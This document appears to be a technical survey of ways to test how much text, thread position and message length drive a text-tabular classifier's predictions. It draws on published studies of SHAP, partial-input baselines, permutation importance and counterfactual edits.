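Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The serialised models' rankings under the two maskers had an average τ of 0.46, so about 73% of pairs were in the same order. Changing only the language model gave an average τ of 0.69 to 0.75, or about 85% to 88% of pairs. Changing only the masker could therefore alter the ranking more than replacing BERT with DeBERTa.

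Burton and Al Moubayed also tested which masker gives more consistent explanations. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa on the fake job postings four times, with different random seeds, and explained the same 1,000 postings with each copy. For every pair of copies, they trained a linear classifier to guess from the SHAP scores which copy an explanation came from. If both copies had the same explanations, the classifier would be right half the time. Their results correspond to an accuracy of about 57% with the new masker and 67% with the text masker.

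This favours the new masker, but the evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and explanations can be consistently wrong. A better argument is that the new masker never splits a number. When Burton retrained the serialised models with the columns in order of importance, accuracy again gave little guidance, as neither masker's order was clearly better.

### One model ranked by column and by phrase

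Burton, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals*, applied the new masker to veterinary records from across the United Kingdom. Their models used the vet's notes, along with details such as age and breed, to predict whether an animal died within 28 days of a consultation. The researchers compared BERT with PetBERT, a language model further trained on veterinary notes.

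Burton's thesis reports results for 1,000 explained records. The best model averaged the outputs of PetBERT and a metadata model with equal weight. Its F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, was 0.844. The metadata model alone scored 0.802, and PetBERT with only the text columns scored 0.811.

In the best model, the notes were the most important column on average, ahead of age. When Burton ranked individual phrases and values from the same explanations, the 100 that pointed most strongly towards survival were all low ages, and 89 of the 100 that pointed most strongly towards death were high ages. This is the clearest real example of one number outranking individual words even though the text contributes more in total.

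Those counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Burton listed exact ages such as 0.61 and 1.55 years as separate items but averaged the scores of any phrase that occurred more than once. The item that pointed most strongly towards death was the phrase "generally slowing down with age", which scored −0.28. Ages of 17 or 18 scored about −0.14. The phrase also repeats some of the information in the age field, so the model can learn about age from either input.

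The veterinary records also show that serialisation doesn't always favour text, because age was the most important column in the serialised models with both BERT and PetBERT. A high score for age doesn't indicate a shortcut, since a vet would accept old age as a reason to expect a higher risk of death.

### Models that read text better use it more

PetBERT gave the notes more weight relative to age than BERT did with every combining method the researchers used. In the stacked models, the importance of the notes minus that of age had a median of 0.04 with PetBERT and −0.13 with BERT. PetBERT presumably extracts more information from the notes because it handles more veterinary terms and abbreviations. A numeric feature such as age can therefore rank highly because the text model is weak, even if the text contains better evidence.

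Shi and colleagues measured permutation importance in two datasets and saw a similar pattern. They shuffled each text column as a unit, so a column's importance wasn't split among its words. Their neural network and stacked model tended to depend more on text than a baseline that represented text by counts of short word sequences. The brand name in a dataset of second-hand goods was an exception, but it was usually a single word, so a better language model could add little.

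The benchmark also shows how much the value of text relative to other inputs varies by task. The best automated system without text explained 10% of the variance in the prices of those second-hand goods, while a network that received only text explained 58%. On the news-category task, the system without text was more accurate, at 55% compared with 31% for the text network.

### When text outranks the numbers

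In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) report that features taken from text ranked well ahead of the others in a SHAP analysis. The classifier they analyzed does not receive the text itself. Instead, a large language model proposes categories that might be useful, such as how specific the main noun in a project's title is, and a cheaper language model reads each text and chooses one value per category. A selection procedure keeps up to ten of the resulting columns that most improve AUC, and a tree-based classifier receives them alongside the original numerical and categorical data.

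| Dataset | Top column made from text | Mean absolute SHAP score | Top original column | Mean absolute SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Specificity of the title's main noun | 2.25 | Country | At most 0.24 |
| Amazon book reviews | What kind of material the review discusses | 0.59 | Date of the review | 0.35 |
| Stack Overflow | Spelling and capitalisation of the title | 1.10 | Main subject tag | 0.67 |

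In Barlier and Skrlj's rankings, a text-based column comes first on all three datasets, but original columns fill six of the top ten places for Kickstarter and five for Stack Overflow. The lead is largest for Kickstarter, where the text is only a title of 3 to 12 words. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that text-based columns "dominate" the rankings and do so more as the text gets richer.

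These scores are a poor guide to how much the text improves predictions. On Kickstarter, the top column scored about nine times as high as the next one, yet all ten text-based columns together raised AUC only from 0.744 to 0.764. On the Amazon reviews, where the top score was much lower, the text-based columns raised AUC from 0.761 to 0.837.

The Stack Overflow classifier also received the lengths of the question's title and body, and neither reached the top ten. This suggests that length doesn't always rank high when developers supply it. But the text-based columns can also carry information about length. In one of the paper's example definitions, the most detailed reviews have "multiple paragraphs" and more superficial ones have "a few sentences".

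The text probably ranks first in this study partly because it was condensed into a few columns. Each column summarises a judgement about the whole text, so SHAP doesn't have to divide the credit among hundreds of words. The veterinary model's results support this explanation, since the notes ranked first when Burton added up their scores, but age filled most of the list without that step.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. Burton and Al Moubayed also gave each text column a single score, and numbers still came first in many of their models. Barlier and Skrlj's text-based columns had another advantage, because the selection procedure chose ten of roughly 1,350 candidates for improving AUC, while the original columns went through no such selection. A ready-made category may also be easier for a tree-based classifier to use than raw text. Separating these causes would require comparing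 classifiers that receive the same text in both forms, with the same numbers and without selecting only the most useful columns.

### Evidence from forums

In Burton and Al Moubayed's toxic-comment models, the comment's text ranked as the most important input with every language model, combining method and masker. The number of likes came second in all the weighted and stacked models. But the metadata in this dataset predicts toxicity poorly, so relying on it would have done little to improve a classifier's predictions.

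*The Role of Emotions in Informational Support Question-Response Pairs* (Jozani, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied a task more like the reply classifier's. Three people labeled each of 2,000 question-response pairs from MedHelp, an online health community. One model predicted whether a question asked for information, and another whether a response provided it. The inputs combined the text with emotion scores and numbers describing the text, the post and the user. The researchers used explanation tools to examine how the emotion scores and the other numbers affected the predictions.

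The labelling rules probably make length a predictor of the label. A response that only tells someone to see a doctor, or only points to another website, doesn't count as providing information, and such responses are probably shorter than most. Jozani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer posts were associated with more informational support and less emotional support. A model could therefore use length instead of checking whether a response contains advice, and a high attribution for length wouldn't show whether the model had also learned to recognise advice.

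There is little direct evidence on thread position. Brew's feature search on ReachOut included the first-in-thread flag but measured accuracy rather than attribution. Published explanations of triage, moderation or support classifiers that receive thread position, message length and text together are hard to find. Claims about how thread position usually ranks therefore have to rely on evidence about other numeric inputs, such as ages, prices and likes.

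### Whether explanation methods find planted shortcuts

Researchers often test explanation methods by planting a shortcut in the data, because they don't know in advance which features a real classifier relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted special tokens in text datasets, trained BERT and an older type of network on them, and checked whether explanation methods ranked those tokens at the top. Some popular configurations did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. They recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, because a method that works in one setting may fail in another.

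Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model didn't use.

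LIME picked out the planted actors' names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers knew which names they had planted, and each name was a distinct word that could receive its own score.

Thread position is easier to notice than a blurred background if the attribution tool scores it as a separate feature. A developer then doesn't have to guess that it might matter, although the score may still be wrong. Message length that a model infers from the text is more like the blurred background, because no single token represents it.

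### Preferences in the methods themselves

An explanation method may also favour certain tokens regardless of the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random so that there was nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences at a time, using ten random seeds. The models predicted the labels of new sequences no better than chance.

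The researchers then recorded which token received the highest score in each test sequence, using six methods that included LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. An unbiased method would give each of the 20 token positions the highest score about 5% of the time, but the results showed systematic preferences that random noise couldn't explain. In one ModernBERT experiment, a simple gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was more even across token positions but gave the highest score to full stops more often than to commas.

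The newer model wasn't consistently less biased. The model more biased toward certain token positions tended to be less biased toward certain tokens. The method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased.

These preferences come partly from the models and not only from the explanation methods. A model trained on random labels still produces predictions, and those may depend more on the first token than on the others. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their overall measure of bias mixes the two sources. But the methods gave different results for the same trained models, so at least some of them must add their own bias.

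Serialised metadata often sits at the start of the input, so a method that favours early tokens may give "position: 3" a high score partly because of where the field appears. Developers can test for this with a check based on Kamp and colleagues' design. They shuffle the labels of their training messages, train another copy of the classifier, and explain its predictions with the same tool. If thread position still ranks first, its rank in the real classifier is weak evidence that the classifier learned a link between thread position and the need for a reply.

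## Tests that remove or isolate an input

Developers can check how much an input matters without an explanation tool, by removing the input and measuring how much worse the classifier does. Training a new classifier without the input shows how much it adds to the other information in the data. Developers can instead remove the input from messages given to the existing classifier, which shows how much that classifier relies on it, but the altered messages may be unlike anything in its training data.

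### Training three models

The most informative version with retraining compares three models:

1. Split the messages into training, validation and test sets, keeping each thread in one set.
2. Train one model on the metadata only.
3. Train a second model on the text only.
4. Train a third model on both.
5. Score all three on the same test messages.

Threads have to stay whole when the data is split because their messages share participants, topics and often quoted text. A text model trained on half of a thread could recognise the other half.

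Suppose the reply classifier's developers get these results:

| Input | AUC | Gain over chance (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Adding metadata to text raises the score by 0.05 (0.83 − 0.78), and adding text to metadata raises it by 0.03 (0.83 − 0.80). Either input alone provides the remaining 0.25 of the total gain of 0.33. Text alone provides 85% of the total gain, though a developer who looked only at the 0.03 might conclude that text is nearly worthless.

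Shi and colleagues found very different results for toxic comments. With serialised inputs, adding metadata to text raised the score by only 0.002, while adding text to metadata raised it by 0.380.

This breakdown is rough because a rise from 0.78 to 0.83 may not mean the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Differences as small as 0.03 can also come from the choice of test messages or from one lucky training run, so developers should repeat the training and resample the test threads. The text model can also pick up message length, which both inputs contain, so part of the 0.25 may come from length. A fourth model that receives only the word count would show how much length can predict by itself.

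### Why this describes the data and not a model

The three scores show which inputs are sufficient, but not which input a particular model uses. The model with both inputs would score 0.83 whether it got the shared 0.25 mostly from the metadata or mostly from the text. Burton's film models had almost identical AUCs, although the description ranked first in one and fifth in the other.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) show that models given the same data can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. They studied benchmarks in which a language model, called the judge, reads the record of an AI agent's work and names the step where it went wrong. In 310 of 311 records from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers planted the errors. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning, without reading any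 of the text, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these labels, was right 58.8% of the time. Four small judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the judges without fine-tuning fell by at most 9. Only the fine-tuned judges depended heavily on the shortcut, although it was available to all the judges.

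### The hypothesis-only baselines of 2018

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of the input. The method became well known through datasets of sentence pairs. Each label says whether the second sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). A model that sees only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to predict these labels.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Paid workers had written each hypothesis to fit a requested label, and their habits made the labels easier to predict. They often added "nobody" or "no" to contradict a sentence, and they replaced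 specific words with general ones such as "animal" to write something that followed from it.

The length of the hypothesis also predicted the label. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer followed from the first sentence. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many of the short ones by deleting words from the first sentence.

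Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. Their model did better than always giving the most common label on six of them, and on one it beat the best published result for models that read both sentences, scoring 86.6% against 80.6%. On another dataset it scored 85.3%, the same as always giving the most common label. A metadata-only model needs the same comparison on a forum where most messages don't need a reply.

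Examples written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three such datasets. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets also did much better on the others than on SNLI, so text from different language models may contain similar patterns.

A successful baseline is less clear evidence about models that see the full input. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models was right on 93.4% of the easy pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaway patterns. But the easy pairs may also be easier for a model that compares the sentences properly. In *Partial-input baselines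 show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed, and found that full models could still use that sentence to override a strong signal in the hypothesis.

### A baseline that finds nothing

It's tempting to treat a partial-input baseline that scores near chance as proof that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why this is wrong. They designed a dataset with one code word in each sentence, so that the pair of code words determines the label:

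| Code word in first sentence | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neutral | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradicts | Follows |

Every code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label on its own. A model that receives both can get every label right without using the meaning of either sentence.

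Something similar can happen with metadata. Suppose developers merge two forums of equal size. On one, all the early messages need a reply and none of the late ones do, and on the other it's the reverse. Thread position alone has an AUC of 0.50, and so does the forum's house style, which a model can detect in the text. Together they have an AUC of 1.00. The calculation from the three-model example gives a shared gain of 0 + 0 − 0.50 = −0.50. A negative shared gain indicates that the inputs predict the label in combination, and the third model is needed to detect this.

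Feng and colleagues also found a milder example in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right on 70.1% of the pairs. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs the model had previously got wrong. One of the newly correct pairs combined the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but children near cameras are usually smiling in the training data.

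A failed baseline therefore rules out only the patterns that one kind of model could find in one part of the input. As Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance.

### Baselines made from position and length

Records of AI agents are numbered sequences of messages, like forum threads. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always labels the last step as the cause of a failure. The rule uses none of the text, yet it was correct between 67% and 96% of the time.

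Most of this comes from how the failures were labelled. If an agent gave up, no single step had ruined the task, so the labelling procedure put the error where the agent gave up, near the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that the researchers could confirm by replaying the record, and on those failures the rule did little better than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif propose scoring every method by how much it outperforms the best position-based rule. They choose between "first", "middle" and "last" on a random half of the records and score the chosen rule on the other half, so that fitting the test data doesn't inflate its score. For the reply classifier, the metadata-only model would be the reference, and the gain to report would be 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03.

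They also found that record length distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.640 across two kinds of customer service tasks. The AUC was 0.740 for airline tasks but 0.456 for retail tasks, where failed runs tended to be slightly shorter than successful ones. This difference is another reason for developers to test each forum separately.

Xu and Gao gave one classifier each step's role, position, length and two format markers, and gave another the step's words. On 148 records with planted errors, the classifier using words got 64.2% right, and the one using structural features got 44.6%. On 320 records with natural errors, the structural features did slightly better, with 63.1% against 58.1%. Which input seems more useful can therefore depend on whether the errors are planted or natural.

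### The ISOT audit

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied these tests to ISOT, a popular corpus for training fake-news detectors. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each genuine article has one of two subject tags, and each fake article has one of six others.

A logistic regression that received only the tag classified every test article correctly. Verma then gave the same kind of model the title and body, and removed two other shortcuts: the word "Reuters", which occurred in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and exact duplicates between the training and test sets, which affected 19.4% of the test articles.

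| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject tag only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, without either | 0.9814 |

Removing all the obvious giveaways left F1 at 0.9814. The model with an F1 of 0.9935 already excluded the subject tag, although the paper's abstract lists the tag's removal as one cause of the fall. The 1.2-point difference therefore measures only the effect of removing the agency's name and the duplicates.

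The remaining signal was spread across the writing style. Words typical of news-agency reports, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, indicated genuine articles, while "video" and "getty" (from picture credits) indicated fake ones. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left an F1 of 0.926, and training on just 543 articles gave 0.933. Message length wasn't the main cause, since the two classes had similar lengths and Verma rescaled the word features to remove the effect of length.

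To test whether this style signal holds across subjects, Verma trained models on some subject tags and tested them on others. The share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12% in the new test set, which lowers F1 even if a model separates the classes just as well. The third column of the next table corrects for this by resampling the test articles to restore the original share. The linear model is the best of four that Verma tried, and DistilBERT is a small transformer.

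| Model and test articles | F1 | F1 with 46% fake | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same topics | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 |
| DistilBERT, same topics | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Linear, new topics | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9872 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.9654 |
| Linear, later dates | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9993 |
| DistilBERT, later dates | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 1.0000 |

DistilBERT was the better model on familiar topics but much worse on new ones, where it classified almost everything as fake. Its AUC stayed high because it still tended to give fake articles higher scores than genuine ones, but its threshold no longer worked. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles, which came from the familiar topics, so ordinary development would not have revealed the problem. Five training runs gave similar results. Testing on later articles barely affected either model, presumably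 because the publishers' styles hadn't changed.

Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements with verdicts from fact-checkers. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so some of this failure may come from the change of format rather than the change of source. The audit is also a preprint by one independent researcher and covers one training corpus. Anyone can easily check its central result, though, by tabulating the subject tags against the labels.

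Deleting a metadata shortcut can leave traces of it in the text. The subject tag indicated the publisher, and so did the writing style. Xu and Gao saw a similar result with one of their agents. A classifier given each step on its own detected every planted error, and it still detected 98.4% of them after Xu and Gao deleted the telltale phrases.

Thread position leaves traces in the text as well, such as "as I said above", quoted replies and thanks. Developers who drop the position field could train a model to predict position from the text to measure how much of that information remains. Such traces are not necessarily harmful. For example, "Still the same this morning" suggests a late message, but it is also a reason to call a moderator.

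### Removal with retraining

Comparing a model with one trained without a feature is known as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as

LOCO(*j*) = average of [ loss of the model trained without *j* − loss of the full model ]

over the test examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The three-model comparison does this for two groups of features, with AUC in place of the loss.

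*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if both models are optimal for cross-entropy (the usual classifier loss), LOCO is non-zero exactly when the feature contains information about the label that the other features don't. For metadata, this condition is P(*y* | *c*, *m*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*). Real models are not optimal, so thread position may have a positive LOCO value simply because the text model missed something in the words.

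LOCO can also make important information look worthless. If two fields mark opening messages, removing either one changes nothing, because the retrained model uses the other. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that two perfectly correlated features both get zero importance even if they are highly predictive, and *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) shows that strong correlation pushes the value towards zero. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends removing related features together. It also warns that retraining produces an entirely different model, which matters if the developers want to understand the one they have already deployed.

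### Removal without retraining

To test a deployed classifier, developers can leave it unchanged and overwrite the metadata in the test messages. Suppose they try this on the classifier with an AUC of 0.83:

| What happens to thread position and word count | AUC | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | |
| Removed, and the model retrained | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Set to their averages, same model | 0.70 | 0.13 |
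| Shuffled across messages, same model | 0.66 | 0.17 |

Without the metadata, the score has to fall by only 0.05, because the text can make up for most of what the metadata provided. This classifier's score falls by 0.13, so it evidently didn't learn to get that information from the text. Both figures are needed to show that the classifier relies on the metadata more than it has to.

The 0.13 figure depends on the replacement values, and part of the fall may come from word counts that no longer match their texts. Removing a large input also can't show which part of it mattered. When Xu and Gao deleted the agent's reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 43.7 points, but the reasoning contained both legitimate evidence and the shortcut.

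### Permutation importance

Shuffling a feature's values across the test messages gives permutation importance:

importance(*j*) = loss after shuffling *j* − loss before

Developers who test a feature by shuffling its values across examples usually average the result over several shuffles. Shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, so it avoids inventing positions such as 0. It hurts performance more than replacing the feature with its average does, because the shuffled values add misleading information. In a linear regression with weight β, setting a feature to its average raises the mean squared error by β² times the feature's variance, and shuffling raises it by twice that.

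Shuffling an input often creates combinations that don't occur in real data, even when each value is real. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that receives sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model's training data included no pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how it extrapolates.

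Hooker and Mentch tested this with simulated data in which they knew the importance of each of ten features. Five had equal effects. When two of these five were strongly correlated (0.9), random forests and neural networks ranked the pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger effect. Linear models kept the correct order because they apply the same weights everywhere.

A second simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ was correlated with *x*₁. A random forest's predictions followed *x*₁ where there was training data, but depended on both features in the regions with no data, where one feature was high and the other low. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many examples into those regions, so *x*₂ appears important although it has no effect on the outcome.

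Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives to unrestricted shuffling: removing the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, or drawing new values for it that fit the other features. All three methods ranked the features the same way in their simulations. The methods also give correlated features less importance, because they measure only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. In a linear model, if the other features explain 81% of the variance in thread position, drawing new values that fit them gives thread position 19% of its ordinary permutation importance. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose further ways to keep the inputs realistic.

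The lower figure isn't always the better one. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier would respond to a wrong position may prefer the ordinary shuffle, for the reasons that favour independent draws in SHAP. A reasonable compromise is to shuffle positions only among messages of similar length and type, and to keep interdependent fields together. For example, "first in thread" should move with position 1, and the word count should stay with its text.

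Permutation importance can also miss reliance on an input because it measures only the change in average loss. Suppose the classifier relies on thread position, but position is unrelated to the label on the forum the test messages came from. Shuffling position might raise one message's predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower another's from 0.8 to 0.5, leaving the average loss unchanged. Developers can detect the reliance by recording how far each probability moves, which doesn't require labels.

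## Tests that change one property or move to new data

Developers can directly measure how much a classifier relies on thread position by changing only the position and counting the predictions that change. This test is easy for numbers that the classifier receives as separate inputs. Message length is harder to test because changing it means rewriting the text.

### Swapping the thread position

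Developers keep each message's text, replace its position with one drawn at random from the training data, and run the classifier again. They might do this ten times per message and then calculate two figures:

flip rate = share of altered copies whose predicted label changes

average shift = average of | *p*(altered copy) − *p*(original) |

Researchers who replace a message's thread position with one drawn at random from the training data should discard draws that match the original position, since these can't change the classifier's prediction. If 30% of the training messages open their threads, keeping the matching draws would make the measured effect on opening messages about 30% too small.

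Suppose the reply classifier subtracts 0.3 from a message's score for each step down the thread, then converts the score to a probability. The table shows how the classifier's output changes when developers move two opening messages down the thread.

| Position | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message about the tablets | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| A more urgent message | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

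Two of the four altered copies of the first message flip, and the average shift is 0.26. None of the copies of the urgent message flip, and the average shift is 0.03, although the classifier applies the same rule to both messages. The number of flips and the average shift therefore depend partly on how many messages are close to the 0.5 threshold. The change in score avoids this problem, because moving either message from position 1 to position 6 lowers its score by 1.5.

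Whether a flip is a mistake depends on the task. An abuse classifier's label should never flip when only the position changes, but some change may be reasonable for the reply classifier, because a late position can mean that earlier advice didn't work.

Averages can also hide a classifier's reliance on position. If a late position raises the probability by 0.2 for complaints and lowers it by 0.2 for thanks, the average signed change may be close to zero. Developers can see both effects in an individual conditional expectation plot, which has a separate curve for each message showing how its probability changes with position. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each curve where the new value is consistent with the example's other features, since the rest depends on extrapolation.

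### Swapping the text

The companion test keeps the numbers and replaces the text with that of another message, the donor. The donor should have the same position and a similar length, or the new text won't match the numbers. If position and word count are the only metadata and both match exactly, the altered message is identical to the donor. Developers can then skip the swap, pair real messages that match on both, and count how often the classifier labels the two differently. With exact matches, the swap creates new combinations only if the classifier also receives other metadata, such as the author's role.

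A perfect classifier's answer would flip only when the two messages in a pair have different correct labels. On the example forum, 70% of opening messages need a reply, so two randomly chosen opening messages have different labels 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A flip rate far below 42% would mean that the classifier gives most opening messages the same answer regardless of what they say.

The two rates are most useful together, as in these invented results:

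| Flips when the position changes | Flips when the text changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | The text determines most predictions |
| 35% | 3% | Thread position determines most predictions |
| 25% | 30% | Both matter, perhaps in combination |
| 1% | 2% | The classifier gives nearly everything the same label, or uses another field |

A high text-swap rate doesn't prove that the classifier uses the content properly. Swapping the text replaces every word, including any that act as shortcuts, such as an actor's name in a film review. The comparison with position swaps is also uneven, because a position swap changes one number while a text swap changes everything the author wrote.

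### Avoiding impossible messages

Some swaps produce messages that could never occur, so fields that depend on each other have to change together, as with shuffling. Changing them separately can also give the wrong total effect because, as Hooker and Mentch point out, the separate effects of two correlated features don't determine their joint effect.

A swapped position can also conflict with the text, as when "Thanks, that worked" opens a thread. Developers can limit swaps to messages of a similar type and ask someone to mark which of a few hundred swaps are plausible. If nearly all the changed predictions come from implausible swaps, they are weak evidence about how the classifier treats real messages.

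Developers can also check the results by training several copies of the classifier. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on simulated data with two correlated features, and the networks' predictions varied much more in regions with little or no data. If five copies of the reply classifier disagree about an altered message, developers should give that message less weight.

Testing on more messages doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows for a regression that shuffling still assigns importance to an irrelevant but correlated feature as the test set grows. But shuffling a feature in a linear model can change the predictions only if the feature has a nonzero weight, so the test still correctly identifies what the model uses.

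### Changing the length of a message

Developers can test whether a classifier implicitly uses message length by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one property of a message but not its correct label. The simplest edit adds neutral sentences, such as "I'm writing this on my phone." If a classifier adds 0.02 to its log-odds score for every word, 40 neutral words will raise a message's probability from 0.80 to 0.90.

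The added words could have an effect of their own, so developers should try several fillers and several amounts. A classifier that relies on length will respond to the amount of filler and react similarly to every kind. Padding can also dilute the original content. Dilution tends to pull confident predictions towards the middle, lowering 0.9 and raising 0.1, while a simple length rule moves both in the same direction. The padded message must also fit within the model's maximum input size, or the software may cut off the sentence that matters.

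If the classifier receives a word count along with the text, developers can change the count, pad the text, or do both. Doing both gives the realistic result. Changing only one helps separate the effect of the supplied count from the effect of the length the model infers from the text, but the count then no longer matches the text.

Shortening a message is riskier because it can remove the reason for the label. One way to control for this is to have a moderator mark the words that justify the label and then compare three versions:

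1. The original message.
2. The marked words alone.
3. The marked words plus enough neutral filler to restore the original length.

The second and third versions contain the same evidence, so if the classifier consistently scores them differently, it is probably responding to length. A second moderator should label the short version without having seen the original, to confirm that the label still applies.

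In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) cut sentences from real news articles, and a BERT-based classifier then labeled most of the articles fake. Its accuracy on real articles fell from about 90% to 12%. In the training data, 72% of real articles reached BERT's 512-token limit, compared with only 45% of fake ones. The experiment did not test a version with filler in place of the cut sentences, so lost content may explain some of the drop.

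Developers can also test for length without editing anything, by measuring accuracy separately for messages of similar length. Suppose the reply classifier gets these results on three equally large groups:

| Words in message | Share needing a reply | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| 21–60 | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| Over 60 | 15% | 85% | 86% |
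| All messages | 42% | 58% | 74% |

The classifier is 16 percentage points better overall than always giving the most common label, but only 1 to 3 points better within each length band. Most of its overall advantage comes from differences between the bands, which a rule based only on length could also use. Narrower bands make the test stricter but leave fewer messages in each.

A classifier that does well within every band may still use length. To check for this, developers can compare its results on messages that fit the length pattern with its results on messages that go against it, using a normally trained model as a control, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne did. For the Amazon and Yelp reviews, they set the cut-off where a classifier using only length would be most accurate. As a quick estimate of the risk, they suggest measuring how much the two classes' lengths overlap, which was about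 90% in the unaltered reviews.

### How UNMASK finds and checks patterns

Developers can run these tests only on properties they have already thought of, such as length or position. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, uses language models to propose patterns and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. Its main experiment used 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each labelled "follows", "contradicts" or "neutral".

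GPT-4o first read the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggested 625 surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a test of whether the second sentence contains "no" or "never". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty patterns. The researchers also removed duplicates, which left 172 patterns.

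The program then measured whether each pattern was associated with a label. The 172 patterns and three labels make 516 combinations, so about 26 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no association were real. The researchers corrected for this and required every association to reappear in the 30% of pairs they had set aside. They also dropped patterns that were too common or predicted the label poorly, merged overlapping ones, and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

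UNMASK had so far measured only association. To look for reliance, the program selected pairs that contained a pattern but whose label differed from the one the pattern predicts. A model that relies on the pattern should give the pattern's label too often on these pairs. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the pairs could differ in other ways, so the researchers also edited them.

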